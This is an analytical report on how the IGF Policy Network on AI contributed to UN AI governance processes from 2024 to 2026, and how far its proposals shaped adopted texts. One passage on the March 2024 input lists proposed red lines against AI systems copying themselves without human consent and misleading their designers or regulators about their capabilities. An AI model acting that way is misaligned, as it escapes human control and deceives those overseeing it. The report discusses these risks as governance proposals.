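# The IGF Policy Network on AI and the UN's AI Governance Processes

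## What is the Policy Network on AI, and how does it take part in UN processes?

The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) is an open working group on AI governance that started in 2023. It is part of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's forum for discussing internet policy. Officials, engineers, company staff, academics and campaigners can all join on the same terms, which makes it "multistakeholder" rather than open only to states.

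Between March 2024 and May 2026, the Policy Network sent written proposals to five UN processes. It wrote to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts whom the Secretary-General appointed in October 2023, and to the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024. The Compact committed states to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the network wrote about the design of both. Its last two submissions went to WSIS+20, the General Assembly's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, and to the first Global Dialogue. Many other organisations also made submissions to these processes, so an adopted text that matches one of the network's proposals is weak evidence that the proposal led to the text.

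### The Internet Governance Forum

The *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (IGF Policy Network on AI, 2025), the network's report on its third year, traces the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) to the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two parts, in 2003 and 2005. Governments ended the second part, in Tunis, by adopting the Tunis Agenda on 18 November 2005, in which they asked the Secretary-General to convene a new forum for policy dialogue. The IGF first met in autumn 2006 and had held twenty annual meetings by the end of 2025. Its next meeting opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026. The General Assembly extended the IGF's mandate by ten years in 2015 and has since made it permanent (IGF, 2026).

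The IGF makes no binding decisions. Its meetings have "no negotiated outcome", in the words of the European Internet Forum, though they inform people with policy-making power. Governments can therefore ignore an IGF group's recommendations without penalty. An IGF group that wants its ideas in an official UN text has to take them to the states or UN-appointed experts writing it.

A secretariat in the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) runs the Forum from day to day. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), whose members the Secretary-General appoints, plans the annual programme and approves the policy groups that work between meetings. Policy networks are one form of this "intersessional work", and they operate alongside more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, called "national and regional initiatives" (NRIs). The Policy Network strongly emphasises the NRIs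 when it describes its own value, since it reaches people who know how AI policy works in practice locally through them.

### Origin and policy briefs

The idea of an AI group came from the IGF's 2022 annual meeting in Addis Ababa. The "Messages" from that meeting, which the IGF Policy Network on AI quotes in its 2025 brief, suggested a policy network "to review the implementation of different principles with appropriate tools and metrics". Read literally, this means checking how well anyone is applying the existing sets of AI principles. The network has instead mostly written policy reports and answered consultations.

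On 22 March 2023 the IGF secretariat invited people to join the Policy Network on AI, in a message that Moreira (2023) forwarded as *Invitation to Join the IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence!*. People joined by subscribing to a mailing list, as they still do.

The network's 2023 policy brief covers the interoperability of AI governance (whether different countries' rules can work together), AI in relation to gender and race, and AI and the environment. The 2024 brief also covers interoperability and the environment, and adds liability for harm from AI and labour conditions across the AI life cycle. Volunteers in four subgroups did the work for the 2024 brief, according to the facilitator Amrita Choudhury in Digital Watch's transcript of the Riyadh session, *Main Session* (2024).

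The IGF Policy Network on AI also draws on its briefs for its submissions. In slides on its 2023 report, the network recommended agreeing on which issues need a global answer and strengthening cooperation between legislators. It made both points again in its first submission, *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Input to the UN AI Advisory Body's Open Consultation* (2024).

### How the network writes a submission

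The IGF Policy Network on AI's work plan for 2024, *Internet Governance Forum Policy Network on AI* (2024), describes how the network prepares submissions to UN bodies. A submission usually starts with a proposal to the members to answer a consultation in the network's name. Any member can make one, and if enough others agree, some of them form a group to write the text. The facilitators, who are MAG members, or a consultant from the IGF secretariat may also prepare the first draft. The draft then goes out on the open mailing list for comments. The Multistakeholder Working Group, which leads the network and meets online roughly once a month, discusses and approves it. The network then submits the text to the UN body running the consultation.

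The approval step has changed over time. The 2024 plan required the consent of the network's steering committee and of the MAG, but the 2025 brief of the IGF Policy Network on AI requires only discussion and approval in the Working Group. The process for the early 2025 submission on the Panel and the Dialogue was somewhere between the two. Members drafted it jointly, sought input from the MAG community, and then ran another round of comments. A submission deserves more weight if the MAG has approved it, because it then has the backing of the body that plans the whole Forum, not only of one network inside it.

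In practice, the network has followed its rules loosely. It filed its input to the Advisory Body in March 2024, but the Working Group did not hold its first meeting of that year until 24 April, according to the IGF Policy Network on AI's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting I* (2024). Any comments on the input must have come in some other way.

The Compact input took much longer. Members agreed on 30 May 2024 to write it, and two facilitators promised a first draft within days, according to the IGF Policy Network on AI's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting II* (2024). The network's letter to the negotiators is dated 23 August. By then the negotiators were on the third revision of their draft.

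The schedule for the WSIS+20 submission was very tight. According to the summary of the network's 29 September meeting, *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting VI in 2025* (2025), the consultant would share the draft right after the meeting, members could comment until Friday morning, 3 October, and the network would submit the text later that day. The Working Group next met on 23 October. If the schedule held, the group approved at most the plan for the submission in a meeting, and members saw the wording only by email. In the submission, the IGF Policy Network on AI's *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence input to the 20-year review* (2025), the facilitators wrote that the network's activities had "the full support" of the IGF ecosystem. This is a reasonable description of the MAG's approval of the network's work for 2025, but it doesn't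 show how many people had read the submission.

Fairly few people take part in the network. The participant lists show 55 names for April 2024, 19 for the May meeting on the Compact, and about 30 for September 2025. An open survey in 2025 on what the network's role should be received 24 responses. Many more people may follow the mailing list without speaking up, and the participants come from many countries and professions. But each submission is probably the work of a few dozen active people at most, so it seems wrong to read it as the settled opinion of a worldwide community.

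### Mandate, money and access

The MAG gives the Policy Network one-year mandates, and members have to make the case for continuing, as they did in its *Proposal for an IGF 2024 Policy Network on AI*. The network has no dedicated budget for carrying out its recommendations. It relies on volunteers and on staff support from the IGF secretariat, mainly a consultant.

The IGF Policy Network on AI had to compete for renewal in 2026. On 3 June the secretariat told the MAG that it could realistically support only four intersessional activities (IGF, 2026), and members of the wider community had submitted over 60 proposals. Later in June the MAG chose the AI network as one of the four (IGF, 2026). In July the IGF (2026) expected substantive work to begin in early August, once consultants were in place. The network had submitted its *PNAI Submission* (2026) to the first Global Dialogue on 7 May,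 before the MAG had decided whether the network would continue in 2026.

The network also has no formal seat in any of the processes it contributes to. Being part of a UN forum gives it contacts, and presumably early notice of developments, but it submits comments through the same channels as everyone else. The Advisory Body took comments through an online form open to individuals and organisations, according to the notice in eTrade for all's *Interim Report*. For the first Global Dialogue, the network filled in a questionnaire that limited most answers to 300 words. CCG and GNI (2026), two organisations outside the UN, answered the same questionnaire.

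### The five submissions and who decided

| Date of submission | UN process | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | High-level Advisory Body on AI | Appointed experts | Final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, September 2024 |
| 23 August 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Member states | Adoption of the Compact, September 2024 |
| January or February 2025 | Design of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Member states | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
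| September or October 2025 | WSIS+20 review | Member states | General Assembly resolution 80/173, December 2025 |
| 7 May 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open forum, with co-chairs | Meeting in Geneva, July 2026 |

Two of the dates are uncertain because the network's documents give different months. The IGF Policy Network on AI (2025) headed its input on the Panel and the Dialogue "January 2025", and the IGF lists it under January on the network's web page, but the main text of the 2025 brief gives February. The WSIS+20 input is headed "September 2025", but the brief's main text and the web page both give October. According to the schedule from the 29 September meeting, members were still commenting on this input at the start of October, so it was probably drafted in September and filed in October. A similar lag could explain the January and February dates, though no meeting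 summary confirms it.

The processes also differed in who had the final say. The Advisory Body's experts wrote their own report and could adopt any argument that persuaded them, but their recommendations were not binding.

Member states negotiated and adopted the Compact, the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue, and the WSIS+20 outcome in the General Assembly. Ambassadors acting as co-facilitators run such negotiations and hear from stakeholders. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain had this role for the Panel and the Dialogue, and Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue ToR and Modalities* (2025) is addressed to them. An outside proposal enters such a text only if the co-facilitators or a delegation take it up and enough other states accept it.

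Judging by timing alone, the network had its best chance to influence the General Assembly with its input on the Panel and the Dialogue. It submitted that input at least a month before 2 April 2025, when stakeholders were discussing the resolution's first full draft, the "Zero Draft". Its WSIS+20 input came later in the process, in response to that text's Zero Draft. Its letter on the Compact came later still, about a month before adoption, when most of the negotiating was presumably over.

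The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments and stakeholders, so a submission could at most influence its themes, its format and the points people raised there. The co-chairs asked for views in a letter of 18 March 2026, which prompted the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). After publishing the questionnaire, they released a draft note on themes and structure, which CCG and GNI mention in their answers of 7 May. The Policy Network submitted its ideas for the format the same day, when the draft was already circulating.

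## What did the Policy Network ask for in 2024, and what did the UN adopt?

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity, had less than a year to advise on how the world should govern AI. Its terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations on "a new international agency", so a powerful new UN body was a real possibility in early 2024.

The UN AI Advisory Body published its first conclusions in December 2023, in the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023). It set out five guiding principles, such as governing AI in the public interest, and seven functions for one institution or a network of them to perform, but did not yet propose any particular institution. It thought regular scientific assessment could start within six to twelve months, and allowed 36 months for enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity with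 "off-switches". It took comments until 31 March 2024 and listed questions for respondents.

Much of the Policy Network's input closely follows those questions. When the experts asked whether common standards for data labelling and testing would help start-ups, the network replied that such standards were essential for smaller firms. It also recommended joint PhD programmes, which the experts had asked about. Where ideas like these appear in the final report, they probably originated with the Advisory Body.

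### The March 2024 input

The IGF Policy Network on AI made its boldest proposals on risk. It wanted "red line" standards for people who develop, deploy or use AI, with impact assessments to check whether anyone had crossed them. It suggested that the red lines could forbid AI systems from:

- copying or improving themselves unless a human has expressly agreed to it
- making it much easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
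- carrying out cyberattacks on their own that kill people or do serious financial or institutional damage
- consistently misleading their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines.

The network proposed two ways to enforce the red lines. The first was a public global "denylist" of people and organisations that had crossed one. The second was a recall mechanism for "contaminated" large models, which an independent agency would have to test before they could return to the market.

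Neither proposal has much detail. The network did not define "contaminated", name anyone to decide who goes on the denylist, or provide for appeals. It also did not discuss how a recall would work once people had downloaded copies of a model. Right after the red lines, it listed much broader duties, including a ban on algorithms that embed bias by gender, race, language or religion. It is unclear whether breaching one of these duties would also put a company on the denylist.

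The network also asked for an international AI governance body, with members from government, academia, business and civil society, to set global standards. Under the proposal, companies could deploy an AI system only after it passed an ethical and social impact assessment. Sub-bodies would cover subjects such as privacy, cybersecurity, existential risks and military use. Much of the money would come from levies on AI companies, in proportion to each company's computing resources and market activity. Independent overseers would guard against companies capturing their regulator.

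The network was more cautious about taxes. It asked only for "rigorous consideration" of automation taxes, as a response to mass displacement of workers, and of consumption taxes on uses of AI that cause major environmental harm. It also asked the UN to "uphold and strengthen" the IGF and its initiatives, including the Policy Network itself.

### A new body or existing structures?

The network did not decide whether it wanted a new institution. Right after describing the levy-funded body, it suggested that existing structures, such as the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) framework, could provide the necessary functions. Later in the same document, it described two options, a new central institution or better coordination among existing ones, but argued only for a decentralised system. It wrote that no external authority can impose coordination in such a system. A body that collects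 levies and blocks deployments would be hard to fit into a system like this.

The two requests could be compatible. States could, for example, create the new body within the WSIS framework or divide its functions among existing UN agencies, but the network did not say which it meant. The IGF, the part of WSIS it knows best, makes no binding decisions, so it could not run a denylist or a recall. Perhaps different volunteers wrote different parts and nobody reconciled them.

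The network's success is harder to judge because it both proposed a governance body and wrote about existing structures. It could have claimed success whether the Advisory Body recommended an agency or, as happened, preferred coordination.

### What the Advisory Body recommended

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recommended seven measures: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network of centres to build AI skills and capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six.

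| The network's request, March 2024 | The Advisory Body's position, September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Red lines, with a way to assess breaches | States may need them one day; not a recommendation |
| Public denylist of violators | Not a recommendation |
| Global recall of contaminated models | Not a recommendation |
| Governance body that sets conditions for deployment | No agency for now; a small office to coordinate |
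| Levies on AI companies to pay for that body | A development fund that takes public and private contributions |
| Taxes on automation and environmental costs | Not a recommendation |
| Stronger support for the IGF | The IGF's annual meeting as one of several existing venues |

The experts decided against an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one and that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". But they thought states might still need one if developers were about to build uncontrollable AI systems, or if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. Such an agency could set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states were meeting their obligations.

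That is fairly close to the body the network wanted, but the experts presented it only as a possibility for later. Their interim report had set a 36-month timetable for enforcement and verification. They therefore moved away from the network's position after receiving its input.

The experts were similarly tentative about red lines. They wrote that a global mechanism to formalise them might "eventually" become essential, and gave the restrictions on human cloning as an example of a red line in another field. They had used the same example in the interim report, where they asked how the world should identify and police red lines. The denylist and the recall directly answered the question about policing, but the experts took up neither.

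The global fund would help countries that lack the computing power, data or expertise to develop AI for their own needs. The experts estimated that this would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind, which was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. The fund has little in common with the levy the network wanted, which would have been compulsory and would have financed a regulator.

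### Three tests of influence

A match between a request and a UN text is only a starting point. Three tests help to show whether the request led to the text:

- **Timing:** Did the input arrive before the drafters had settled the passage?
- **Distinctiveness:** Was the request unusual? If many others made it too, the drafters would probably have written the passage anyway.
- **Citation:** Does the adopted text or the drafting record credit the input?

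An input that came after the passage was written cannot have caused it. A citation would be the strongest evidence that an input did, but a missing citation proves little where drafters rarely name the people who commented.

The Advisory Body did change its position on the request to support the IGF. Its interim report does not mention the IGF. Its final report suggests that discussions of AI policy could use the IGF's annual meeting, along with events run by three UN agencies: the AI for Good meeting, UNESCO's forum on AI ethics and a trade and development conference called eWeek. A footnote suggests the IGF for "multi-stakeholder engagement and dialogue".

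The timing suggests that the request could have influenced the experts. The network submitted it in March 2024, during the consultation, and the experts added the IGF at some point between the two reports.

The Policy Network was not alone in proposing a role for the IGF. In its feedback on the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, the US government suggested that the IGF could support dialogue on making countries' AI rules work together. Its motive differed from the network's, since it considered any new UN panel or fund premature and wanted to use existing forums. The Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and at least one other probably mentioned the IGF. The body's members may also have thought of the IGF without prompting, since it is one of the UN's best-known meetings on digital policy.

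The experts also cited no submission in the passages on the IGF. An annex lists the Advisory Body's consultation meetings in 2024, and the only IGF event among them is the Russian Internet Governance Forum, a national meeting held on 9 April. Neither the global IGF nor the Policy Network is listed. This is weak evidence against influence because the annex covers meetings, not written comments. Elsewhere in the report, the experts attributed points to "feedback" or "consultations" without naming anyone.

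At most, the network may have been one of several voices in favour of mentioning the IGF. The mention also falls well short of the request, since including the IGF in a list of venues does nothing to strengthen it. The denylist proposal, by contrast, came in time and was unusual enough that finding it in the final report would have been good evidence of influence, but the experts did not recommend it.

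### The Global Digital Compact

Member states had nearly finished negotiating the Global Digital Compact when the network wrote to them. The first full text, the Zero Draft, already proposed a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue (CADE, *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*). A second revision followed on 26 June 2024 (Digital Watch, *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*, 2024).

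On 11 July the negotiation's co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, put a third revision to states under a "silence procedure", in which the text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. If one does, negotiators reopen only the disputed parts, as the DNS Research Federation explains in *Making sense of the internet*. States objected. On 19 July, three days after the deadline, the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) complained that the UN had still not published the draft.

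The network's letter of 23 August addressed the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024). The fourth revision is dated 27 August, four days later, and states adopted the Compact on 22 September. If the network had sent its letter in early June, soon after its members agreed to write one, the negotiators would have received it before they issued the second revision.

The letter is much milder than the March input and contains nothing about red lines, denylists, levies or taxes. The IGF Policy Network on AI concentrated on interoperability and asked for changes to four paragraphs:

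- **Paragraph 49**, on the general approach to AI governance: add that governance frameworks should be adaptable, transparent and "reflective of global needs".
- **Paragraph 57**, on AI standards: call on regulatory agencies as well as standards organisations, and cover "regulatory norms" as well as standards.
- **Paragraph 60**, on building capacity in developing countries: add "policy assistance".
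- **Paragraph 61**, on cooperation with developing countries: make computing resources "accessible" as well as affordable.

Only the change to paragraph 57 would have made much practical difference, because it would have asked regulators to bring their rules closer together. The other three changes would have been hard to credit to the network even if states had accepted them, since many organisations could have suggested words like "transparent" and "accessible".

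None of the four changes is in the adopted Compact. States still call only on standards organisations to work on interoperable AI standards, and still promise only "affordable" computing resources. The silence procedure is a likely reason. Only a state could break the silence, so the network needed a government to object to these paragraphs or raise its wording in the final talks. The August consultation, which the DNS Research Federation describes as a series of two-minute statements with little real debate, was a poor place to persuade one.

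The Compact supports interoperable AI governance, one of the network's main themes. But that commitment was already in the third revision, and the network praised it in its letter, so the letter cannot have caused it.

The network made no requests about the IGF. The Compact's third revision already reaffirmed the IGF as the "primary multistakeholder platform" for discussing internet governance and committed states to support it, including with voluntary funding. It also gave the IGF and its national and regional networks a role in following up on the Compact.

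Four days before the network wrote, Vint Cerf, chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel, and Carol Roach, chair of the MAG, sent a letter urging the negotiators not to weaken these passages (Internet Governance Forum, 2024). They also warned against a "parallel track" of UN digital processes with no link to WSIS. Others had lobbied for the IGF much earlier. ICANN (2024), which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, saw the Zero Draft's support for the IGF as one sign that negotiators had listened to the technical community, including ICANN.

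The adopted Compact still describes the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for internet governance. When its fourth revision appeared, Fiona Alexander wrote to an ICANN mailing list that it kept to the "2005 status quo" on internet governance, which she thought a pity given the IGF's funding problems. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society replied in *GDC Rev 4 released* that postponing the contentious questions was the best available compromise, and looked ahead to the WSIS+20 review.

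The network also proposed no changes to the two most consequential paragraphs on AI. In paragraph 55 of the third revision, states committed to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In paragraph 56, they left the design of both to a later negotiation, with input from stakeholders. The network sent its views on the design to that negotiation in early 2025.

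## Did the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue follow the Policy Network's proposals?

The Scientific Panel works much as the Policy Network proposed, except in how the UN picks its members. The network wanted the Global Dialogue to grow out of the IGF, but the General Assembly made it a separate UN meeting, in a resolution that does not mention the IGF.

The network made its proposals in reply to questions from the ambassadors who led the negotiation. The form for written replies was open from 1 to 21 February 2025, according to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page, so the network probably filed its proposals that month. The ambassadors issued their first outline on 28 February.

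### The early 2025 submission

The IGF Policy Network on AI asked for an open call for nominations to the Panel. An independent selection committee, with members from all stakeholder groups, would assess the candidates and advise the Secretary-General. Panel members would serve for three years, with about a third rotating each year, and would choose two co-chairs from among themselves. They would write annual reports on priority themes, with short briefs in between. The network also wanted the Panel to publish its minutes, take suggestions for themes and let outsiders comment on drafts.

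The Policy Network's submission was less clear about who should sit on the Panel. It called for "more weight" for people with a background in research and science, but also for equal participation by technologists, lawyers and social scientists. These requests are consistent only if law and social science count as science, as a later passage suggests they do.

The network mainly asked the UN to derive the Dialogue from an existing multistakeholder mechanism, "particularly the IGF". It suggested that the Dialogue could meet once a year, in line with the IGF's annual meeting. It also proposed a new Multistakeholder Advisory Committee, which sounds much like the IGF's MAG, to support both the Dialogue and the Panel, and a small secretariat to work closely with the IGF's. The network named itself three times among the groups that the new bodies should work with.

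It also suggested that, besides a chair's summary, the Dialogue produce papers recommending a "generally recognized minimum framework for AI governance". It did not say what the framework should contain.

### What the General Assembly adopted

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its record.

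| The network's request, early 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open call for Panel nominations | Published open call with set criteria | Adopted |
| Independent multistakeholder selection committee | Secretary-General recommends 40 people, General Assembly appoints them | Not adopted |
| Three-year terms, with a third of members rotating each year | Three-year terms, no rotation | Partly adopted |
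| Panel chooses its two co-chairs | Panel elects one from a developed and one from a developing country | Adopted |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Compulsory for candidates and, after appointment, for members | Adopted |
| Annual reports and shorter briefs | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs as needed | Adopted |
| Public minutes and open comment on drafts | No provision | Not adopted |
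| Dialogue derived from the IGF, possibly meeting alongside it | Separate platform, meeting alongside other UN events | Not adopted |
| Multistakeholder Advisory Committee | No committee; two Co-Chairs identify the main topics | Not adopted |
| Small dedicated secretariat, close to the IGF's | Support from existing UN staff and resources | Not adopted |
| Chair's summary and a recommended minimum framework | Co-Chairs' summary, then talks among states on "common understandings" | Partly adopted |
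| Panel informs the Dialogue, and the Dialogue informs the Panel | Panel presents its report at the Dialogue; no formal route back | Partly adopted |

The network's requests that states adopted were mostly common ideas. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the ambassadors' outline, already included open nominations, at least one assessment a year and specialised briefs. The Zero Draft of 19 March added three-year terms and disclosure of interests. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) also asked for an open nomination process in its comments on that draft, and welcomed the disclosure rule. The network's submission came early enough to influence all of these documents, but it would be hard to show that it did.

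The election of co-chairs is slightly better evidence that states followed the network's proposals. Under the Zero Draft, the Secretary-General would appoint the co-chairs. By the second revision in June (UN, 2025, "rev2"), the members were to elect them, as the network had asked. But over the same months states also took the final say on Panel membership away from the Secretary-General, and the new rule on co-chairs may simply have been part of that shift.

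The disclosure rule became stricter during the talks, but Derechos Digitales and six other civil society organisations have a better claim to that change than the Policy Network. The Zero Draft had required disclosure only at nomination. In April, the seven organisations asked for it to continue after appointment. The second revision extended it as they had asked, and the final resolution made it compulsory.

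On rotation, successive drafts moved away from the Policy Network's proposal. The Zero Draft gave the first group of experts two years instead of three, so that later terms would not all end together. The second revision dropped this, and all 40 members now have terms of the same length. The General Assembly could still change the system when it reviews the Compact in the session that starts in September 2027.

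### How the selection committee disappeared

The selection committee is the most interesting of the network's failed requests because it appeared in the early texts. The Elements Paper, which came out a week after the deadline for written submissions, proposed an open nomination process "overseen by a selection committee". Given the timing, the network could have had some influence, but the paper credits nobody for the idea. It describes its contents as the key elements from consultations with member states, and mentions the stakeholder consultation separately.

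The committee then went through three more versions:

- **Zero Draft, 19 March:** There was no selection committee. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect a further 40 people to an advisory committee.
- **First revision, 15 May:** An Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would appoint a single 40-member Panel. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explains that states would nominate and elect half of the committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half.
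- **Second revision, June:** The committee was gone. The Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" of 40 for the General Assembly to appoint.

Even the May version fell short of the request, since CADE's account mentions no seats reserved for business, academia or civil society. The human rights organisation Global Partners Digital still preferred it. Its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the second revision "a clear regression" and urged states to give stakeholders a broader role in selecting the Panel. The final resolution did not restore the committee, but it added that no more than two Panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and that UN employees cannot serve.

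The network's idea, or one very like it, was in the text twice, but states removed it during negotiations, so its failure here had little to do with timing or drafting.

### The argument for housing the Dialogue in the IGF

The IGF had much less success and is not mentioned in the Elements Paper, the Zero Draft, the second revision or the resolution. Badran and Fiumarelli (2025) noticed the direction of the talks as soon as the Zero Draft came out, in an exchange on an ICANN mailing list titled *Zero Draft for the GDC Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI*. Badran observed that the plan was for a new forum "not coinciding with the IGF" and wondered who would pay for it. Fiumarelli asked how the Dialogue would differ from the Policy Network.

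Supporters of the IGF had different reasons. The Policy Network wanted to avoid duplication and keep costs down. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, suggested holding the Dialogue alongside the IGF because the people who discuss AI policy already gather there. It also wanted a forum for sharing good practice, without "prescriptive recommendations". The seven civil society organisations wanted the Dialogue to complement existing discussions on AI and feed them into the IGF. They too opposed using it to negotiate new rules, though their main worry was that governments would dominate.

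The civil society organisations argued that the Compact had affirmed the IGF as "the main forum". This stretches the text, since the Compact gives the IGF that status only for internet governance and created a separate Dialogue for AI. The argument is more natural if AI governance is seen as a branch of internet governance, but the Compact does not settle whether it is.

The case against the IGF is harder to document because the objections on record concern the role of states and don't name the IGF. In June 2025 the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, refused to support the draft resolution as it stood. According to Global Partners Digital, their position centred on the primacy of member states in AI governance and left little room for other stakeholders. The IGF, where ministers and campaigners take part on the same terms, would be an unlikely host for a process built on that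 principle.

There were also practical obstacles. States wanted the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold talks among governments and agree on "common understandings", while the IGF does not negotiate outcomes. They also decided that the Dialogue would alternate between Geneva and New York, whereas the IGF met in Norway in 2025 and is about to meet in Nairobi. The IGF's mandate was still up for renewal in August 2025, and the General Assembly made the forum permanent only at its next session, as DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) notes. It is unclear how much these obstacles influenced the negotiators.

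States responded to the worry about cost by scheduling the Dialogue back-to-back with two existing events, the AI for Good summit in 2026 and the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation (the STI Forum) in 2027. They also told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". This greatly weakened the argument that using the IGF would save money. The network had itself named AI for Good as a platform the Dialogue should draw on, so the choice of venue for 2026 was partly in line with its submission.

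### The Panel's members and first report

The call for Panel members ran until 31 October 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025). The ITU, the UN agency behind AI for Good, says the Panel's 40 experts come from academia, industry, civil society and the technical community. This is fairly close to the mix the network wanted, although the resolution reserves no seats for any of these groups. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist from Canada.

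The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety.

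The experts completed the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). That would have left little time for the consultations the network wanted, which included open calls for themes at the start and public comment on drafts at the end. The Panel plans consultations and thematic briefs for its later work, however.

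Some civil society groups complained that the Panel led with opportunities and said too little about bias and context-specific risks. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights and technology, recorded the complaint in its report on an event about participation in AI governance. The Panel's central warning is about risk, but the critics seem to have wanted attention to different risks, such as discrimination and data extraction.

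### The May 2026 submission

By May 2026, where to house the Dialogue had been settled, and the IGF Policy Network on AI no longer asked the UN to derive it from the IGF. The Policy Network now described the Dialogue as a "network-of-networks" that would connect existing forums without controlling them. The IGF, the Policy Network and the NRIs could serve as a distributed observatory for the Dialogue, reporting how AI rules work in practice in different regions, including places that rarely send representatives to Geneva.

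This is a more realistic role, and probably the one the IGF is best placed to fill, since its national and regional forums already exist. But the network gave no plan for who would collect the information, how anyone would check or compare it, or who would pay. These gaps are serious because the network is a group of volunteers.

The network wanted to judge the Dialogue's success by whether it enabled meaningful participation and turned discussion into "coordinated implementation". It said developing countries should be able to shape priorities and get the money and training to carry out policies. Under its proposal, the Dialogue would recommend ways to use existing UN bodies for this, including a working group on data governance and the Scientific Panel. The Panel is a strange choice because the resolution limits it to reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

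The questionnaire let respondents choose up to four of the resolution's seven themes as priorities. The network chose safety, transparency and oversight, interoperability, and capacity-building. It did not choose human rights as a separate theme, but it referred to rights in its reasons for choosing the others.

Under safety, the network called for "red lines" against practices such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation. These replace its March 2024 red lines on dangers such as lethal cyberattacks. The network also dropped the denylist and the recall of models, and asked instead for audits, traceability and independent validation. The new red lines do much less about the dangers that worried the network two years earlier, but they are easier for governments to accept. The EU's AI Act already prohibits forms of both social scoring and subliminal manipulation.

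The boldest proposal was for the Dialogue to become a "preparatory space for a Global Pact on AI Governance". The network did not say whether the pact would be binding, but it presumably meant a voluntary one, since it conceded in the same answer that binding harmonisation "may not be feasible". Even a voluntary pact would face resistance. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, the US official Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reads his speech as sceptical of voluntary agreements as well.

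The network also proposed a format for the Dialogue in which working groups would produce guidelines and audit tools, government representatives would lead sessions together with other stakeholders, and participants would test rules against simulated incidents. The resolution allows at most two days for the Dialogue, including a plenary, a segment for senior officials and the Panel's presentation, so there was little room for this kind of work.

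### The Geneva meeting and the Co-Chairs' Summary

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Accounts of its size differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page also gives 163 delegations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The higher numbers might include people who registered but did not come, though neither CADE nor the EEAS explains the difference.

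A joint secretariat of the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office supported the meeting. The IGF secretariat had no part in it. In the UN's opening session, *Setting the Scene*, the organisers mentioned 1,600 written contributions, and the Policy Network's was one of them.

The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

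- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout AI's life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so existing initiatives need more coherence and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it.

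None of the four mentions the IGF or the Policy Network, and none contains a red line or proposes a pact. The last resembles the network's requests for interoperable rules and closer links between forums, but CCG and GNI made almost the same request on the same day. Their list of forums includes the IGF and overlaps heavily with the network's.

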